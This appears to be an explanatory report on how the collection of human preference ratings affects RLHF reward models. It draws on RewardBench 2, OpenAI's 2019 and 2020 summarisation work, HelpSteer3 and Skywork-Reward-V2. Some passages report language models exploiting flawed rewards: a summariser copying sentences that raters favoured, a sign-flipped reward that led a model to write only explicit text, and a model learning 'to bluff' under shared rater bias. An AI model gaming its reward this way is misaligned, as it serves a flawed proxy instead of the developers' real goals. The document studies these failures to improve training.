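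Random rating errors shrink the gaps between rewards, which reduces their variance. A developer can restore the overall spread by rescaling the rewards, as Razin and colleagues did for their comparisons. A bias that raters share may produce large, consistent gaps that make training move quickly in the wrong direction. Something similar happened in Razin and colleagues' tests with one public reward model, which had the highest variance for every language model they tried. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score, but not larger gains in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

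### RewardBench 2

The largest of these comparisons is more reassuring about random error than about bias. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test in which a reward model usually has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. They used answers they could check without relying on raters' preferences, including by program and by hand. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, a higher score on an earlier version of the benchmark went with worse results after RLHF.

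Scores on the new test predicted well how good reward models were at picking the best of several answers. When 113 reward models each picked from 16 answers by the same language model, their scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. To test RLHF, Malik and colleagues trained one language model separately with each of 17 reward models and measured its average result on nine tests. Before this training, its average was 54.1.

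| Reward model | Score on RewardBench 2 | Language model after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Same family as the language model, strong | 68.7 | 59.8 |
| Same family, decent | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Same family, weak | 42.0 | 56.4 |
| Same family, below chance | 21.9 | 54.2 |
| Same family, worst | 6.1 | 38.0 |
| Different family, strongest of all | 72.9 | 54.5 |

Within the same family, every reward model that scored at least 49.8 and whose training data covered the kind of prompts used in RLHF led to a result near 60. A developer with such a reward model might spend a lot on removing random error from the ratings and see no improvement in these tests. Two reward models from the same family that were trained only on other prompts scored about 66 but led to results of just 57.0 and 58.5. The most accurate reward model barely helped because it came from a different family than the language model. Malik and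 colleagues advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of simply using the top-scoring one.

The worst reward model was trained on preferences that the researchers had deliberately flipped. It scored 6.1, while a reward model that learned nothing would score about 25, so its errors must have been consistent. Training against it lowered the language model's score by 16 points, while training against the nearly random reward model did not change it. Real raters aren't wrong about everything, but they can make the same mistake about one kind of answer. If that kind is rare in the nine tests, the average could stay near 60 even as the model learns to bluff.

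## Changes to how ratings are collected, and their measured effects

In 2019, OpenAI used about 60,000 human choices to train a small language model to summarise, but the model mostly copied sentences from the source text. The next year, OpenAI collected ratings in a slower, more expensive way and got much better summaries. These two projects are the best-documented case of a developer changing how its raters work. Later projects have measured the effects of a few individual changes, mostly on reward models.

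### 5,000 labels an hour

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Raters from Scale AI picked the best of four continuations of a passage of fiction, or of four summaries of a news article or Reddit post. The researchers wanted ratings to arrive during training so that the reward model could keep learning from the language model's latest answers. According to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019), this meant about 5,000 labels an hour, each returned within 30 minutes.

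Scale AI normally sent each task to several people and held back finished batches until it knew more about the raters. It had no time for either on this job, so it relied on hidden gold tasks, which it called benchmark tasks at the time. Several trusted raters did a small sample of the tasks, and a task became a gold task when almost all of them chose the same answer. Software then gave more gold tasks to any rater whose quality seemed to be slipping. Raters who did badly lost access to the job, but by then some of their choices could already have been used to train the reward model.

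In one Scale AI job, raters had to choose the most vividly descriptive continuation, and the correct answer was usually the longest. They could pass the gold tasks by always picking the longest option, which Scale AI called "far more lucrative than acting honestly". An audit showed a dip in quality, and the average time per task was falling. Scale AI then added gold tasks in which the longest option was wrong and gave them extra weight. This is a sensible fix, but it depends on someone first noticing the shortcut.

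### Summaries made of copied sentences

No one noticed a similar problem in the summarising jobs in time to fix it. The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the trained models' summaries 55% of the time for Reddit and 60% for news.

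The raters had some reason to prefer copied sentences, which are usually accurate, because their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from each source, 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on human-written summaries. But accuracy doesn't easily explain why raters also preferred copied text to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that checking for copying is very easy, so raters who mainly did that could work quickly. They concluded that raters had been judging something different from the quality the researchers wanted, and that data quality was probably what limited their results.

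Scale AI's gold tasks were unlikely to reveal this. Their answers came from agreement among trusted raters, so if those raters also favoured copied sentences, others who did the same would have scored well. The gold tasks also used text from the original model, so as training made the model's new answers look less like the old ones, an attentive rater could have told tests from real work.

In another run, a software bug reversed the sign of the reward. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers discovered this only when they woke up. A rater can see such a problem long before it shows up in an accuracy score, and the researchers suggested letting any rater halt training, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line.

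### What OpenAI changed in 2020

For the second project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. During paid training, new raters sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and occasionally discussed disagreements by video call. They also collected ratings in large batches, which left more time to check them.

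The task also changed. Before seeing the original post, raters wrote down what they understood each summary to mean, which helped expose ambiguous wording. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale. They still faced some pressure to work quickly, because the researchers kept only trainees who met minimum standards for both speed and agreement, and later dismissed the worst performers.

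The table compares agreement on Reddit summaries in the two projects. The raw percentages aren't directly comparable, because raters chose among four options in 2019 and between two in 2020. The last two rows correct for chance as Cohen's kappa does, assuming that random choices would be spread evenly across the options.

| | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 25% | 50% |
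| Raters with researchers | 38% | 77% |
| Researchers with one another | 61% | 73% |
| Raters with researchers, corrected for chance | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Researchers with one another, corrected for chance | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects, so the second task was probably no clearer than the first. Raters' agreement with the researchers, corrected for chance, roughly tripled. The 2019 paper also gives this agreement as 46% in one place, apparently a mix-up with the rate at which raters agreed with one another, but even 46% would be only 0.28 after the correction. The 77% in 2020 is for comparisons between two summaries from the same model. Over the whole training set, the rate was about 73%, or 0.46 after the correction.

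The new summaries were also better. Raters preferred the ones from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only on human-written summaries.

We can't credit any one change for this, because pay, training, contact with researchers, batches and the rating form all changed together. The models were also larger, and the researchers restricted the human-written summaries to a narrow range of lengths. The researchers also started from a model already trained on human-written summaries, which may explain much of the drop in copying. In the 2019 project, a model that started this way copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit posts, even though it learned from the same kind of hurried ratings.

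Given the second project's results, some of what looked like careless rating in 2019 was probably a fair judgement of bad summaries. On news articles, the better-trained raters still preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, scoring the sentences 6.23 out of 7 and the summary 5.54. The researchers looked at 20 cases where a rater's scores for the two differed by at least three points. In 13, the human-written summary had left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. These summaries were highlights from news websites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

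OpenAI kept much of this process for a later project, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A second rater often gave detailed feedback on the first rater's work, and the first rater could then reply.

### What hourly pay costs

Hourly pay removes the direct reward for choosing the longest option and moving on to the next task, but OpenAI did not test it separately from the other changes in either project.

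The cost depends on how long raters take when they aren't paid to hurry. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons and reported that the work took "thousands of labeler hours", plus a lot of the researchers' own time. If the total was 3,000 labeler hours, each comparison took about 2.8 minutes and would cost about 93 cents at $20 an hour. The posts were short, and the summaries were at most 48 tokens, or about 35 words. Comparing two 500-word answers from a modern chatbot with the same care would cost several times as much, because reading them alone takes about 4.2 minutes.

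### Dropping weaker raters

A vendor that keeps accuracy scores can discard the work of low scorers. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out raters who agreed less often with others did not help the reward model. They also found that leaving out choices that raters had made with low confidence made the reward model worse, even though those choices were less useful than confident ones.

This is some evidence that a low score doesn't make a rater's data worthless. It isn't a full test, because dropping raters also reduces the amount of data, and the researchers had already dismissed the worst raters. The result could have been different with someone clicking at random. But for raters who pass a basic check, differences in score may not be worth acting on.

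### Several raters per pair

When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice among three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If each rater independently had a 72% chance of matching the researchers on every pair, agreement would have risen to 81%. We would expect a smaller gain if some pairs are harder than others and raters tend to make the same mistakes on them. The researchers' own choices were also inconsistent, which limits how high agreement could go.

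A developer can spend the same money on three ratings of one pair or single ratings of three pairs. If errors are random, the amount of information in a rating is roughly proportional to (1 - 2e)², where e is the error rate. If we treat the researchers' choices as correct, a single rating has an error rate of 28% and is worth 0.19 on this scale. The majority choice of three ratings has an error rate of 23% and is worth 0.29. Single ratings of three pairs are worth 0.58 in total, twice as much as the majority choice. OpenAI usually collected one rating per comparison for much the same reason.

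Having several raters is much more useful for finding out where people disagree. A single rating can't show a developer that three out of four raters chose the warm answer for the panicking presenter. Using several raters also makes sense for gold answers, where one mistake can affect many raters' scores.

Agreement can also rise when people talk to each other. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. One of them may have noticed something the others missed, or the most persuasive person may have convinced the rest.

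### A "no preference" option and repeated pairs

A rating scale can let raters say they have no preference, as the 2020 project's did. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave raters six levels of preference and an option to mark both answers as invalid, but no option for a tie. Some pairs still tied when the researchers averaged several raters' choices, and they left these pairs out of training.

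Neither project compared a form that allowed ties with one that didn't. A "no preference" option is easy to add, and it would keep a meaningless choice between two greetings out of the data. But raters might also use it when they have a slight preference, and the 2020 result suggests that unsure choices are still worth collecting. Raters paid by the task could click it on every difficult pair, so the option would probably work best with hourly pay or a check on raters who use it unusually often.

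Showing raters some pairs twice is also fairly cheap. A rater with a five-minute AET does 348 tasks in a 29-hour week, so repeating 5% of them means about 17 repeats and adds about 5% to the cost. One week of repeats is too few to judge a rater. If a typical rater makes the same choice 68% of the time, as in the small test with a three-day gap, the margin of error on 17 repeats is about 22 percentage points. After four weeks it falls to 11 points, which is enough to distinguish a typical rater from one who chooses at random and so makes the same choice half the time.

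### Written reasons

Wang, Zeng and colleagues asked raters to justify each preference in 10 to 50 words. Their guidelines also required 50 to 250 words explaining each answer's overall score. For two answers, that adds up to 110 to 550 words, which take about 3 to 14 minutes to type at 40 words a minute. Many raters have less time than that for the whole task.

A written reason gives a reviewer something to check and makes it harder for a rater to choose an answer without reading it. It may also turn up useful disagreements. Ziegler and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of comparing several. Two people may disagree about which fault is worst but still agree that both are real. NVIDIA's main results compare whole datasets, so they don't show how much the written reasons helped.

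### Expert raters

More than 6,400 people in 77 countries worked on HelpSteer3-Preference. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics tasks, work experience for programming tasks, and fluency in the language for non-English tasks. Three to five raters judged each comparison. They could check facts with search engines but could not use language models.

The data was good by 2025 standards. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on it and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which check whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their best scores were 82.4% and 73.7%, at least five points higher than the same language model scored when trained on the best earlier dataset they tried.

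It is much less clear that the raters' expertise was responsible. If programmers are better judges of code, a reward model trained on their ratings should judge code better too. The table shows the results of training on one group's ratings at a time.

| Ratings used for training | Comparisons | Code questions in RM-Bench | Coding questions in JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 63.1% | 59.5% |
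| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| Programming | 8,857 | 65.5% | 54.8% |

The programmers' ratings didn't give the best result on either test, and they gave the worst on JudgeBench. JudgeBench scores move in steps of about 2.4 points, which implies only 42 coding questions, so the gap between 59.5% and 54.8% is two questions. The researchers attribute the result to having told programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests score only correctness. That is plausible, and it means the instructions may matter more than the raters' qualifications.

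Experts cost more than other raters. Mercor's advertisement offered $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions and answers, about four times the $14 that TELUS Digital estimated for rating search results. Expert pay is hard to justify for simple comparisons, such as choosing the friendlier of two greetings, but non-experts may be unable to spot a mistake in a medical or financial answer.

### Very high agreement after filtering

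HelpSteer3-Preference also has a high weighted kappa of 0.89. (The weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones.) But the researchers calculated it after keeping the three ratings of each pair that agreed most and removing pairs on which even those three differed widely. Selecting ratings this way can greatly increase agreement. For example, if five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three will always make the same choice, so keeping the three that agree most gives perfect agreement. The effect was smaller for NVIDIA's raters because they had more options and some pairs had only three raters, but the 0.89 still mainly describes the filtered data, not how often raters agreed before filtering.

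The multilingual ratings had the lowest agreement in the data, with a kappa of 0.86, yet the reward model trained on them got the highest RM-Bench score of the models that give a single number. It was also less affected by length, choosing a short correct answer over a long incorrect one 78.3% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the model trained on the English ratings.

This doesn't mean that lower agreement is better. A different vendor supplied the multilingual raters, and the prompts were different and possibly easier. The English model also did better on JudgeBench and improved the chatbot much more when used for RLHF. But a developer who chose between the two datasets by agreement alone would have missed the difference in how they treat length.

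### Better tools for the same raters

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of a single group of remedies. It compared three ways of working, using the same raters and keeping the rest of the process the same. In the first, raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also saw notes written by an AI model, including the type of task, what the user probably wanted and how to judge that particular pair. In the third, they followed a strict procedure and could use search engines and AI models. They had to look up facts and have an AI model run any code, but they made the final decision.

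| What raters had | Average score of the reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new ratings | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes and guidelines | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search, AI models and a strict procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each method used a different set of pairs so that raters wouldn't remember their earlier choices. Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore easily be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to be chance.

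The same people did all three jobs, so the large gain must have come mostly from their working conditions, not their ability. A rater's accuracy score would carry over from one job to the next, even though their data was much more useful in the third job than in the first. If this holds for other workforces, vendors might get better data by spending less on ranking raters and more on giving them ways to check answers.

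The experiment didn't separate search engines from AI models, so it can't show whether NVIDIA was right to ban AI models. It also doesn't settle whether AI use should be banned in general, since using a model to check a fact is quite different from asking it which answer to pick. Raters who consult the same model could still repeat its mistakes.

If a pair of 500-word answers contains ten claims, checking them at 40 seconds each adds almost seven minutes to the 4.2 minutes of reading. A rater would finish about five pairs an hour, compared with 12 at a five-minute AET, so each rating would cost more than twice as much. AI tools may reduce the extra time, but a vendor that requires this checking still has to give raters longer for each pair.

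### Sending only some pairs to people

Skywork, the AI developer behind this experiment, started with 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. People carefully labelled some of the first million or so, AI models labelled the rest of that million, and software filtered the remaining pairs without further human help. People therefore checked at most about 4% of the final data. If we round Lambert's estimates to a dollar per human rating and a cent per AI rating, having people rate all 26 million pairs would cost $26 million, while having people rate one million and AI models rate the other 25 million would cost about $1.25 million.

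To decide which pairs needed attention, Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested their reward model on the pairs that people had labelled. Wherever it did badly, they looked for similar pairs for AI models to label next. The number of new pairs, k, depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people preferred:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 - p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

The researchers added eight similar pairs if the reward model was wrong, four if it gave the right answer a probability of 60%, and one if that probability was 90%. They also gave the AI models examples of similar pairs that people had already judged.

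In a test of one round, filtering the new data with AI models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points, and showing the AI models human-labelled examples added another 0.9. This strongly supports keeping some people in the process, although current AI models are stronger than those of 2025 and might well do better.

The finished 8-billion-parameter reward model was also much less influenced by superficial features than its predecessor of the same size. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, its accuracy was 86.5%, up from 49.3%. Careful curation can evidently remove much of the shared bias when curators know what to look for.

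But this method selects pairs on which the reward model and people disagree, so it can miss errors they share. If both favour confident answers, they will agree on those pairs, which then get no extra attention. In the large automatic stage, software also kept many pairs without a new judgement because the reward model's preferences already matched their labels. A developer could reduce this problem by sending people a random sample as well as the difficult pairs, with enough time to check the facts.

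### The case for more, cheaper ratings

All these remedies cost money, and sometimes that money is better spent on more ratings. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests with 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. More ratings also cover more subjects, which matters for a chatbot that people ask about almost anything. A developer can tolerate a fair amount of random error in exchange for a lower price.

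The case for fast rating is strongest for simple judgements. Ziegler and colleagues got good results on cheerful and descriptive writing with the same high-speed system that failed on summaries. Each style needed only 5,000 ratings, and 20,000 worked no better. Paying for research time or expert raters would have been a waste for these styles.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on their starting reward model, whereas about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier public model, which was almost nine times as large. Many of the uncurated labels came from AI models, so the result doesn't directly compare careful and hurried people. But it shows that a developer can't count on a larger dataset to make up for bad labels.

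Better ratings can also go to waste. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, bought human preference data over six weeks and saw no meaningful improvement in its tests. The team was doing this for the first time and wasn't ready to use the data. A developer in that position would do better to train on a small batch first and read some of the ratings before paying for more or better ones.
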